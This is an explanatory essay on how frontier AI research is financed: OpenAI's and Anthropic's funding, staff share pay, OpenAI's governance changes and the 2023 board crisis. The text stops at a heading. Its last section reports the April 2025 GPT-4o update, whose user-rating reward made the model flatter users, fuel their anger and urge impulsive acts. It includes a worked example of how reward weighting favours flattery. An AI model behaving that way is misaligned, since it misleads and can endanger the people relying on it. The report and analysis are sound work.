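# How frontier AI research is paid for, and what happens to pay and safety when it is not sold

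## Who pays for frontier AI research, and when

A frontier laboratory is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are standalone companies, while Google, Meta and SpaceX run laboratories inside much larger businesses. To build a model, a laboratory rents or buys many thousands of specialised chips, uses them to process huge amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, and then tests and adjusts the result. It can charge customers only after that, usually through monthly subscriptions or a fee for each unit of text the model reads and writes.

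The costs therefore come first, and they are large. OpenAI spent $34bn in 2025, $19bn of it on research and development, against revenue of $13bn, according to Financial Times figures cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Investors keep covering the gap.

A laboratory may shelve a finished model because of safety concerns, keep it for internal use (such as writing its own code or running its own research), or offer it only to a few chosen customers. A model kept off general sale for any of these reasons is a withheld model. Governments could also postpone or forbid sales by law. If such limits became common, they would raise the question of who would pay the researchers.

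### The objection to limits on sales

An opponent of limits can reason as follows.

1. A laboratory pays its researchers, and pays for the computers they work on, with investors' money, because sales do not yet cover the cost.
2. Investors hand over that money because they expect the laboratory to sell what the researchers make.
3. A limit on sales lowers the profit that investors can expect.
4. Investors who expect too little profit stop paying.
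5. So a limit on sales ends the researchers' pay, and the research ends with it, including research on safety.

The premise about investors' money fits OpenAI in 2025 well, but it fits Anthropic less well. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3bn and an operating loss (the cost of running the business minus revenue) of only $693m, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. The step from lower profits to no funding at all is weaker. Investors accept many things that lower their profits, and whether a particular limit drives them away depends on its size and on whether competitors face it too. The conclusion also treats "pay" as one thing, although the people involved receive different kinds of payment at very different times.

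### Where the money comes from

Independent laboratories raise most of their outside money by selling new shares. The buyers become part-owners, and the company has no set date for repaying them. Stan reports that OpenAI raised $122bn in a single funding round in early 2026, at a valuation of $852bn. Many of these buyers invest other people's savings. Investors in Anthropic's $13bn round in 2025 included the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and state investment funds from Singapore and Qatar, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*.

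In a stock-market listing, the company receives money only from the new shares it issues, and existing shareholders keep the proceeds of any shares they sell. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 raised $81.3bn. The company expected to receive about $79.4bn of that, and earlier shareholders took the rest, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

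A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares later. Suppose a note will convert into a million shares worth $10 each, so the company records a debt of $10m. If the shares rise to $50, the company owes its lender shares worth $50m and records a $40m loss. This is called a non-cash charge because no money leaves the company. Roughly $34bn of Anthropic's net loss of nearly $42bn for 2025 was a charge of this kind, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Treating the full $42bn as money spent on research would overstate the company's real shortfall about fivefold.

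With ordinary debt and leases, a laboratory owes fixed payments whether or not its models sell. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, an article from October 2026, reports that SpaceX, which runs the Grok chatbot, agreed a $40bn deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and server hardware. The article also describes growing unease among investors about AI spending on borrowed money.

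A larger business can fund its own laboratory by cross-subsidy, using the profits of one activity to pay for another, as Meta does with advertising and AI research. But according to the same article, Meta was also aiming to raise up to $95bn from shareholders, so a profitable parent does not free a laboratory from investors altogether. Grants and donations can, because donors ask for no financial return. The economist Arrow (1962) observed in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that most basic research had always been done outside industry, by universities, government and private individuals. However, none of the sums above came from a grant.

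The remaining source of money is revenue from customers. Laboratories often quote it as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Investors may well set a share price by this projection, but a laboratory cannot pay wages with it, and the revenue it goes on to book can differ a good deal. Anthropic's run rate was $1bn at the start of 2025 and $5bn by August, but its booked revenue for the whole year was $4.59bn, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, because it earned much less in the early months.

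### How laboratories pay their staff

US employers who hire from abroad must report base salaries to the government. OpenAI's filings show that its researchers earn $245,000 to $685,000 a year before bonuses and shares, Inc. Russia reported in February 2026. Senior safety work pays on the same scale. OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness, a post concerned with AI risk, at $555,000 a year plus shares, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*.

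Many of these people get more in shares than in salary. *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*, a 2025 Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that share-based pay at OpenAI averages about $1.5m per employee across a workforce of roughly 4,000. That is about $6bn, or 46% of OpenAI's revenue for the year. The figure was 15% for Google and 6% for Facebook in the year before each went public. Shares normally vest, or become the employee's own, only after a set time in the job. OpenAI told staff it would drop its rule that they had to work there for six months before any of their shares vested.

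Paying people in shares costs a company no cash. Existing shareholders bear the cost, because each new share reduces the percentage of the company they own. At the $500bn valuation that OpenAI reached in October 2025, $6bn of shares is a little over 1% of the company. The same sum would have been a larger percentage at the lower valuations of earlier years.

Before a company lists on a stock market, its staff can in practice sell their shares only when the company arranges it. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6bn of shares to a group of investors, according to *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* in the Swedish business paper Dagens PS. The staff received this money without any customer having to buy anything, though the investors would hardly have paid such a price without expecting customers later.

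OpenAI's London office is a useful case because British law requires it to publish accounts. Its staff costs in 2025 were £258m for an average of 110 people (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). The Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság breaks this down into £87.4m in wages and salaries, £167.8m in shares and about £2.8m in pensions and other benefits (*Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban*, 2026). Cash pay therefore averaged about £790,000, and shares made up roughly two thirds of the package. The best-paid researchers probably raise these averages considerably.

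The London company is funded by its American parent rather than by British subscriptions. It carries out research and other services for the parent, which reimburses its costs and adds a margin, so it made a profit in 2025 while the group lost billions. Arrow discussed the same "cost-plus" arrangement in military contracting, where, he wrote, "Payment is independent of product". A researcher in London is paid this year whether or not the model she worked on is ever sold.

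Rivals' offers push pay up further. Hindustan Times reports that during 2025 Meta offered some researchers and executives hundreds of millions of dollars, in rare cases $1bn, and hired more than 20 people from OpenAI. It also reports that OpenAI gave some of its own staff one-off bonuses worth millions. Meta could afford its offers because it sells advertising. The amount a leading researcher can earn depends only loosely on the revenue from her last model.

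Cash pay is also a modest part of a laboratory's budget. If all of OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees had earned the London average of about $1m, their pay would have come to about $4bn of the $34bn the company spent. Computing costs more. Anthropic spent almost $9bn on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Mint. A laboratory short of money could keep paying salaries long after it could no longer afford chips, but its researchers could not do much frontier research without them.

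### Who collects first, and who bears the loss

If a laboratory finishes a model and never sells it, its employees keep the salaries they have already been paid. Their shares may lose value if investors conclude that the company will earn less, and some employees may lose their jobs later if cash runs low. Dagens PS remarks that OpenAI's staff have in practice made the same bet as its investors, since they need the company to list and its valuation to hold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company would not list that year because safety work had to progress further first, which postponed the staff's payday but did not cancel it.

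Founders usually wait longer than a laboratory's other staff to sell their shares. When Anthropic went public, restrictions on the co-founders' shares lasted up to a year, while other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Chip and cloud suppliers collect as they deliver, often under a fixed computing commitment, which is a contract to pay for capacity whether or not the laboratory uses it. By the time it listed, Anthropic had committed itself to about $895.4bn of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8bn due within 12 months. These bills are no smaller if a model goes unsold. If a laboratory fails, its creditors have a claim ahead of its shareholders, so suppliers are better placed than investors. But suppliers still bear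 risk, because a laboratory can keep a promise to pay for computing many years ahead only if it goes on earning or raising money. Some suppliers have taken on further risk by becoming investors themselves. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26bn of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the listing, The Tech Portal reports. If Anthropic's models stopped selling, these companies' Anthropic shares would fall just as a large customer ran into trouble.

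Investors are paid last. Anthropic has told prospective shareholders that it does not expect to pay a dividend "in the foreseeable future", according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, so shareholders can get money back only by selling their shares. An early investor can sell at a large gain before the laboratory has made any profit, as long as a later investor expects profits to come. Whoever holds the shares when that expectation fails bears the loss. Large sums are at risk. OpenAI had raised more than $185bn by June 2026 and was not close to profitability, according to the Los Angeles Times's *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future*.

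The objection is therefore wrong about a model that a laboratory has already built, because its makers have been paid. It has more force for the next model, which needs new money. Savings can let a laboratory go longer before it needs that money. The newsletter writer thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised about $141bn by mid-2026 and still had about $131bn on hand. That would cover salaries for years without a single sale, though the computing commitments would use it up much sooner.

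### How much of an invention's value its maker keeps

Investors care about how much of a model's value the laboratory can turn into income. Economists use "appropriability" for the share of an invention's value that its maker can capture, and Arrow gave the classic account of why that share tends to be small.

Research produces information, which costs very little to pass on, so society gains most when everybody can use it for free. But then the inventor earns nothing. Charging for information is also hard. A buyer can copy it and resell it. Buyers also cannot judge what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have no reason to pay. Employees who move to a competitor take what they know with them, as the people Meta hired from OpenAI presumably did. Patents help only in part, since other inventors learn from a discovery and build on it without owing the original inventor anything.

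Research is also risky, and Arrow saw no good way to insure against its failure, because a researcher with a guaranteed reward has less reason to succeed. He concluded that private firms will invest too little in research, especially basic research, whose results are used mainly in further research.

Arrow's paper describes one partial remedy, a large corporation with many projects, each small relative to its total revenue, so that successes cover failures. OpenAI was far from that position in 2025, when it spent $6bn more on research than it received in revenue. It spreads the risk across outside shareholders instead. Arrow warned that this also weakens incentives, because managers no longer receive the full reward for their decisions, and he mentioned profit-sharing as a substitute. The large share awards at frontier laboratories work in much the same way.

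Selling access over the internet avoids some of these difficulties, because customers receive answers and never the model itself. A firm can also keep an invention to itself and use it to raise its own profits. Arrow included this among the ways to earn from research, but cautioned that the owner may be less able to exploit the information than others would be. This caveat applies to a laboratory that withholds a model and uses it internally. The laboratory can use the model to write software, but it has no hospital or bank in which to use it.

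Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming have kept about 2.2% of the total gain from innovation since the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Innovators capture around 7% at first, but their advantage then shrinks. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) extended the estimates to major industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction of the gain.

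He also applied the idea to the technology boom of the late 1990s. If the new internet-era firms could have kept 90% of the value they created, their shares should have gained about $6 trillion, close to the actual gain between 1995 and 2000. Nothing in the post-war record made 90% plausible. Investors in AI may be similarly overestimating how much value firms will keep, and if they are, research funding could run out even without any limit on sales.

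The 2.2% figure is an average across very different industries over half a century, and nobody has shown that it holds for AI. Innovators can still profit at that rate, because a small share of an enormous gain can repay the research many times over. If the share is similarly low for AI, the public loses far more than investors do when a limit stops a worthwhile project, though investors lose more if the project would have done serious damage. Arrow's comparison of private and social benefit counts what inventors and buyers gain but leaves out the harm an invention does to people, so his finding that firms do too little research cannot settle whether a dangerous model should go on sale.

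### Delay, ban and lost customers: a worked example

In this hypothetical example, a project costs $10bn, which investors must put up now. They discount future income at 20% a year, so $1.20 a year from now is worth $1 to them today. At that rate, the sales they expect are worth $15bn today, after the cost of serving customers. If every sale slips by *t* years, that value falls to $15bn ÷ 1.2^*t*. Investors fund the project if the value is more than $10bn.

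| What investors expect | Value of sales today | Funded? |
|---|---|---|
| Sale as planned | $15.0bn | Yes |
| Six-month delay | $13.7bn | Yes |
| Two-year delay | $10.4bn | Yes, barely |
| 50% chance of a permanent ban | $7.5bn | No |
| Six-month delay in which rivals take 40% of the customers | $8.2bn | No |

Delay alone does little damage, and it would have to last about 2.2 years before the project stopped being worth funding. The table somewhat understates the harm from long delays because it leaves out bills due during the wait. After a two-year delay the project is only $0.4bn ahead, and a few months of payments under a large computing commitment could use that up.

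A permanent ban is much worse for investors, since the income never arrives. A one-in-three chance of a ban would bring the project down to break-even. The outcome depends on what the ban covers. If the developer could still use a banned model internally, and that use were worth $5bn, the project would break even at a 50% chance of a ban, because half of $15bn plus half of $5bn is $10bn.

All the figures in the table describe a decision that investors make before they spend the $10bn. If the ban surprises them after they have spent it, the researchers have already been paid and the investors take the loss. Pay suffers on the next project, because after that experience investors think a ban is more likely. The managers of a laboratory with a finished model have a steady reason to hurry, since each month of delay costs them about $230m in today's money even if no rival exists.

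The cost of a delay depends most on whether rivals also wait. A six-month delay costs $1.3bn if every laboratory waits, but $6.8bn if one laboratory waits alone and loses 40% of its customers. Of that $6.8bn, $5.5bn is business lost to competitors. According to thezvi's reading of its stated position, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside its offices whatever others do, but will slow its research only as part of an industry-wide effort. These costs give a firm in Anthropic's position good reason to say this, but a firm that simply preferred not to slow down would say the same thing, so the statement alone is weak evidence of its motives.

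Arrow gives another reason why holding back costs a laboratory less when its competitors do the same. If a firm without competitors earns a profit *P* from its present product and would earn *P′* from a better one, it gains only *P′* − *P* from the better product, whereas an outside inventor with no existing profit to lose can gain all of *P′*. Arrow used this to argue that monopolists have less reason to innovate. Similarly, if all laboratories hold back at once, each keeps selling its existing models and forgoes only the extra profit from the improvement. A laboratory that holds back alone also loses part of *P*, as customers leave its older model for a competitor's new one.

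Restraint by all has to cover every seller customers could realistically turn to. Drug companies work under this kind of rule, since none may sell a new medicine in a given country before testing it. If a rule for AI bound American laboratories but not foreign ones, the American laboratories' situation would be much more like the last row of the table.

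## How OpenAI's need for capital changed who controls it

OpenAI started in 2015 as a charity with no products, customers or shareholders. It wanted to develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (quoted in OpenAI, 2024). Donors gave $137m in cash, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft added at least $100m in free or discounted computing. Elon Musk, one of the founders, gave about $38m, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Ten years later the charity still appointed the directors, but investors and staff owned about three quarters of the company that develops the AI.

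### Investors with a capped return

The founders had expected progress to depend more on researchers' ideas than on computers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was chief scientist until 2024, testified in 2026 that they changed their minds in 2017, after an OpenAI program beat an elite player at a video game. To go further, they would "need a big computer". Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports that they discussed raising money through a for-profit company, and that Musk did not object but wanted control and most of the economic interest. The founders could not agree, and Musk left the board in early 2018.

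In March 2019 the charity set up a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money and give its staff a financial stake. OpenAI (2019) said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. At the time it estimated it needed about $10bn to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The cash donations came to about 1.4% of that.

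OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above the cap going to the charity. If an investor put in $10m and the stake eventually earned $1.5bn, the investor would keep $1bn and the charity would receive $500m. Until the stake has earned $1bn, the investor gains from each additional sale as an ordinary shareholder would. A cap this high mainly determines who gets the money if the company becomes enormously valuable, and it gives investors little reason to accept a delayed or withheld model.

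OpenAI negotiated separate profit caps with later investors. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". The post also cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, the cap would double in about four years and be about six times as high after ten, so it would hardly limit a patient investor's returns.

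OpenAI had other safeguards. Investors and staff signed agreements that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the mission and investors' interests might conflict. The company also planned to focus on research, "not commercial products", and to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI.

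OpenAI gave up that last intention within about a year. According to its later history, by 2020 it had to show that its technology could earn revenue before it could raise more capital, so it built its first product. The safeguards didn't prevent this, because it didn't require investors to outvote anyone. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license its technology, but a laboratory that has to keep raising money will find it hard to turn that option down.

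### What Microsoft received for $13bn

Microsoft became OpenAI's largest investor, investing $1bn in 2019, $2bn in 2021 and $10bn in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). It received a share of profits and a licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology. It could also place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI and take part in "major decisions" that affected its commercial use of the technology.

OpenAI also bought computing from Microsoft, so part of Microsoft's investment came back as sales. Quartz puts Microsoft's total revenue from the relationship at roughly $9.5bn. GeekWire reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92bn on the $13bn investment, or about seven times as much. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

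Microsoft had no power to choose OpenAI's directors. When Nadella was asked at the trial what recourse Microsoft would have had if OpenAI ignored its suggestions, he answered "None", according to The American Bazaar. Microsoft's early agreements with OpenAI also gave it no rights to technology that OpenAI developed after reaching AGI. On paper, the charity therefore kept both the power to appoint the company's leaders and the rights to what might be its most valuable technology.

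### November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Altman by four votes to none. Five days later it took him back.

The directors' reasons had more to do with Altman's honesty than with any particular model. Sutskever, who was on the board, had written a report for other directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unfavourable to safe AGI. Natasha McCauley, another director, testified that the board doubted it could trust what Altman told them, Piedmont Exedra reports. Helen Toner, also a director, said the decision was about trust and not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). The law firm WilmerHale, which later reviewed the events for OpenAI, also concluded that the decision was not driven by concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Toner and McCauley pointed out that staff,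 the press and the public never saw the firm's report, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*.

The board told the public only that Altman had not been "consistently candid". At one meeting, executives said the executive team would quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. About 95% of the staff then signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned, according to Entrepreneur, and Sutskever signed it too.

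Many of those who signed had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86bn. The day after the dismissal, Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the sale was in doubt. After Altman returned, the sale was set to go ahead, for up to $1bn of stock and possibly more, according to Heeter and Clark in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. A journalist interviewed on the podcast *Artificial* (2024) named the sale as one reason employees backed him. She also said they found him inspiring and believed they were building one of the most important products in the history of technology.

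Employees who resigned would normally have lost valuable shares or at least put them at risk. Microsoft largely removed that financial risk by offering jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, it had done the legal work for a new subsidiary to employ them. The American Bazaar reports Nadella's estimate that hiring them and matching their pay and shares would cost nearly $25bn. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a figure of up to $29bn. Either sum is far larger than the planned share sale, although employees may not have known the amount when they signed.

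It is hard to tell how much the money mattered, because employees loyal to Altman would have signed the same letter without it. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, testified that he changed sides because he feared the upheaval would destroy OpenAI. The board had also given employees almost no reason to support it, which would have hurt it even if no one had been paid in shares. The share sale probably added support to a position that was already popular. Microsoft's offer shifted the balance of power more, because it made the employees' threat to leave believable.

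The board used its legal right to dismiss Altman, but OpenAI still needed researchers and computers to do its work. Microsoft already supplied the computers, held a licence to the technology and was ready to employ the researchers. If the directors had refused to bring Altman back, the charity might have controlled a company with almost no staff. According to Atkins, Nadella denied demanding Altman's return. He had no need to demand it, because Microsoft could have hired the researchers and continued the work itself.

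An analysis in Fortune (2023) concluded that "the money won" and that OpenAI would move further from its "safety-first roots". The first claim fairly describes who had more bargaining power. The episode is weaker evidence about safety, since the board was not trying to stop a release. A board that did try to withhold a profitable model would face the same staff and investors, but it might have a better case to make to them.

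Three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal left the board. Nadella objected to two possible replacements because of their ties to Google and Amazon, which compete with Microsoft. He had suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined in March 2024. But Microsoft's influence had limits, since OpenAI initially chose none of the 13 or 14 candidates Microsoft had put forward.

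### Computing for the Superalignment team

Four months before the crisis, OpenAI had set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could keep control of AI far more capable than themselves. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, another senior researcher. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing capacity it had secured by then, over four years.

Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that products had taken priority over safety. People familiar with the team told reporters that it had never received close to the promised share. OpenAI disbanded the team shortly after Sutskever left.

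Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. The company said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups. Neither Altman nor the company said how much computing the team had received. Because the promise ran for four years, a shortage in the first ten months did not necessarily break it. But once the team was gone, outsiders had no simple way to check whether OpenAI kept it.

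Rosie Campbell worked on a separate safety team, which OpenAI dissolved at the end of 2024. She testified for Musk's side that the company had become less focused on research and more on products. OpenAI let members of the dissolved teams look for other jobs inside the company, but she saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do, and left. Safety researchers could keep their salaries and still lack the chips or the team they needed for their research.

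Under cross-examination, Campbell accepted that commercial AI products needed huge amounts of computing, but she said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Sutskever disagreed about what research requires, telling the court, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. If he is right, a laboratory that refused investors' money could avoid their pressure but could not study the most capable systems unless somebody else gave it access.

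### The conversion of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI said it wanted to replace the capped structure. It wrote that investors were willing to back it but, at this scale, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The company would run OpenAI's operations, and the charity would turn to projects in health care, education and science. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan and feared that the company would be free to become a normal business, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

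The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, pressed for changes. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the charity would stay in control, but it still planned to drop the profit cap. Altman gave a different reason for dropping it in a letter (OpenAI, 2025), writing that the cap had made sense when it looked as though one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies.

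That argument has some merit. If a single company captured much of the world's income, a cap would stop a few investors from owning that income, but competition makes this outcome less likely. Investors also influenced the change. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, made a $22.5bn investment conditional on OpenAI completing it.

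OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group, a stake worth about $130bn. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also received a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

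A simplified example shows what the charity gave up and gained. It assumes that the caps on all investors and employees totalled $300bn, an invented figure, and leaves out the warrant.

| Total paid out by the company | Charity's share under the caps | Charity's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200bn | nothing | $52bn |
| $405bn | $105bn | $105bn |
| $1,000bn | $700bn | $260bn |

The charity does better under the new terms if OpenAI is moderately successful and much worse if it is enormously successful, although the warrant would make up some of the shortfall. David Schizer, an expert on charity governance hired by Musk's lawyers, testified that the charity had given up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return. When a lawyer for Microsoft replied that the charity's stake had since grown to about $200bn and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not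 afford, Schizer answered that the charity could have had more.

#### Who can stop a release

The Foundation's power over the company comes from a special class of shares that lets it alone appoint the directors, and remove them. Its 26% stake would not be enough for that. The attorneys general added further conditions, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out:

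- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. Within a year, at least one other Foundation director must also stay off the company's board.
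- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission.

These rules are stricter than those for an ordinary public benefit corporation, whose directors may trade safety off against profit. But they apply only to safety and security matters, so much of their effect depends on who decides whether a commercial decision, such as an early launch, counts as one.

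When the conversion took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Nadella later acknowledged he knew of no full-time employees at the Foundation before March 2026, which suggests it had few people of its own until then to check what the company told it.

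The Foundation's wealth may also make its directors reluctant to stop a release. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, the board's chair, announced a $25bn programme for health research and protecting society against AI risks. If halting a release cut the value of OpenAI's shares by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $13bn on paper, over half the cost of that programme. Even a director who cared nothing for profit would therefore have a charitable reason to allow the release. The profit caps created a similar conflict, since the charity received nothing until investors and staff had been paid in full.

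Microsoft's position improved too. Its return no longer had a cap, and its rights to OpenAI's models now ran until 2032 and covered models developed after AGI. An independent panel now had to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. In the same agreement, OpenAI committed to buy a further $250bn of Microsoft's cloud services (OpenAI, 2025). That is about 19 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue, and halting a release would not reduce the commitment.

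### The accounts for 2025

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13bn, $3bn above its target, Stan reports, using Financial Times figures. It spent $34bn, including $19bn on research and development and nearly $6bn on sales and marketing, which leaves about $9bn for everything else. All the cash donations it received in its years as a charity would have paid for less than three days of its 2025 research and development.

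Spending therefore exceeded revenue by $21bn. The Financial Times put the net loss higher, at about $39bn. The extra $18bn is probably mainly non-cash charges, like the revaluations in Anthropic's accounts, since running costs cannot explain it. If the $34bn of spending also includes the roughly $6bn of shares that OpenAI gave its staff, as accounting rules normally require, about $24bn of the net loss used no cash. The remaining $15bn or so is a better guide to how much OpenAI needed from investors that year, though payments for equipment and changes in its debts would alter the figure.

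OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, but said that some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company" (Eadicicco and Duffy, *OpenAI files for IPO*). A listing need not affect the Foundation's special shares. But if OpenAI halted a release, thousands of new shareholders could respond by selling. That could lower the share price, which would make the next round of funding more expensive.

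### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He claimed they had broken the charitable trust under which he gave his money and had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. He wanted the court to turn OpenAI back into a nonprofit and remove Altman and Brockman from the board. He also asked for more than $130bn to go to the charity, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

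After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to reject the case on 18 May 2026. They found that Musk had known of the restructuring plans by 2021 and had missed the three-year deadline for suing, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case.

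The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, whether Microsoft had helped it do so, or whether the charity had received a fair price. The testimony about November 2023 and the safety teams was given under oath, but no court has ruled on what it proves. The judge also restricted questions about the 2025 conversion because it happened after Musk sued.

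Musk said he would appeal, but he would first have to overturn the finding that he sued too late. The attorneys general's authority over OpenAI does not depend on his case. California agreed not to object to the conversion on the condition that the information OpenAI had supplied was accurate and complete, and it reserved all its other rights.

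## GPT-4o and advertising in ChatGPT

A laboratory that wants revenue from the public needs people to like its chatbot and come back to it. In April 2025 OpenAI trained an update of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, using a measure of what users liked. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Ten months later the company began selling advertisements in ChatGPT, which gave it another reason to hold people's attention.

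### The April 2025 update

OpenAI refines its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For this GPT-4o update, the company added a signal based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

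Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. A user says he will quit his job tomorrow with no savings, and the model could either answer candidly or cheer him on.

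| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The candid answer scores higher as long as the thumbs signal counts for less than 37.5% of the total. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though nobody at the company asked for it.

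The update then generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it when their ratings and usage were compared with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests before release tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

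The company had to weigh favourable numbers against a few experts' unease. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, including for users' mental health. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

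OpenAI promised several changes to its release process. It would:

- treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good;
- test for sycophancy before release;
- give more weight to expert testers' impressions;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model early;
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

The promise to block launches is the strongest, because it allows staff to overrule a popular result. But OpenAI itself still decides whether a problem is serious enough to block a launch.

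Users' approval shaped the GPT-4o update twice, first as a reward in training and then as the main argument for release. A company that depends on consumers' goodwill has good reason to trust such evidence, but the episode doesn't show that OpenAI released the update to make money. OpenAI's account does not mention revenue, and ChatGPT carried no advertising at the time. Users' reactions also helped OpenAI notice the mistake within three days, and the company could easily go back to the older version, which was ready to use. It might have taken much longer to notice a subtler kind of flattery that users enjoyed.

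### Advertisements arrive

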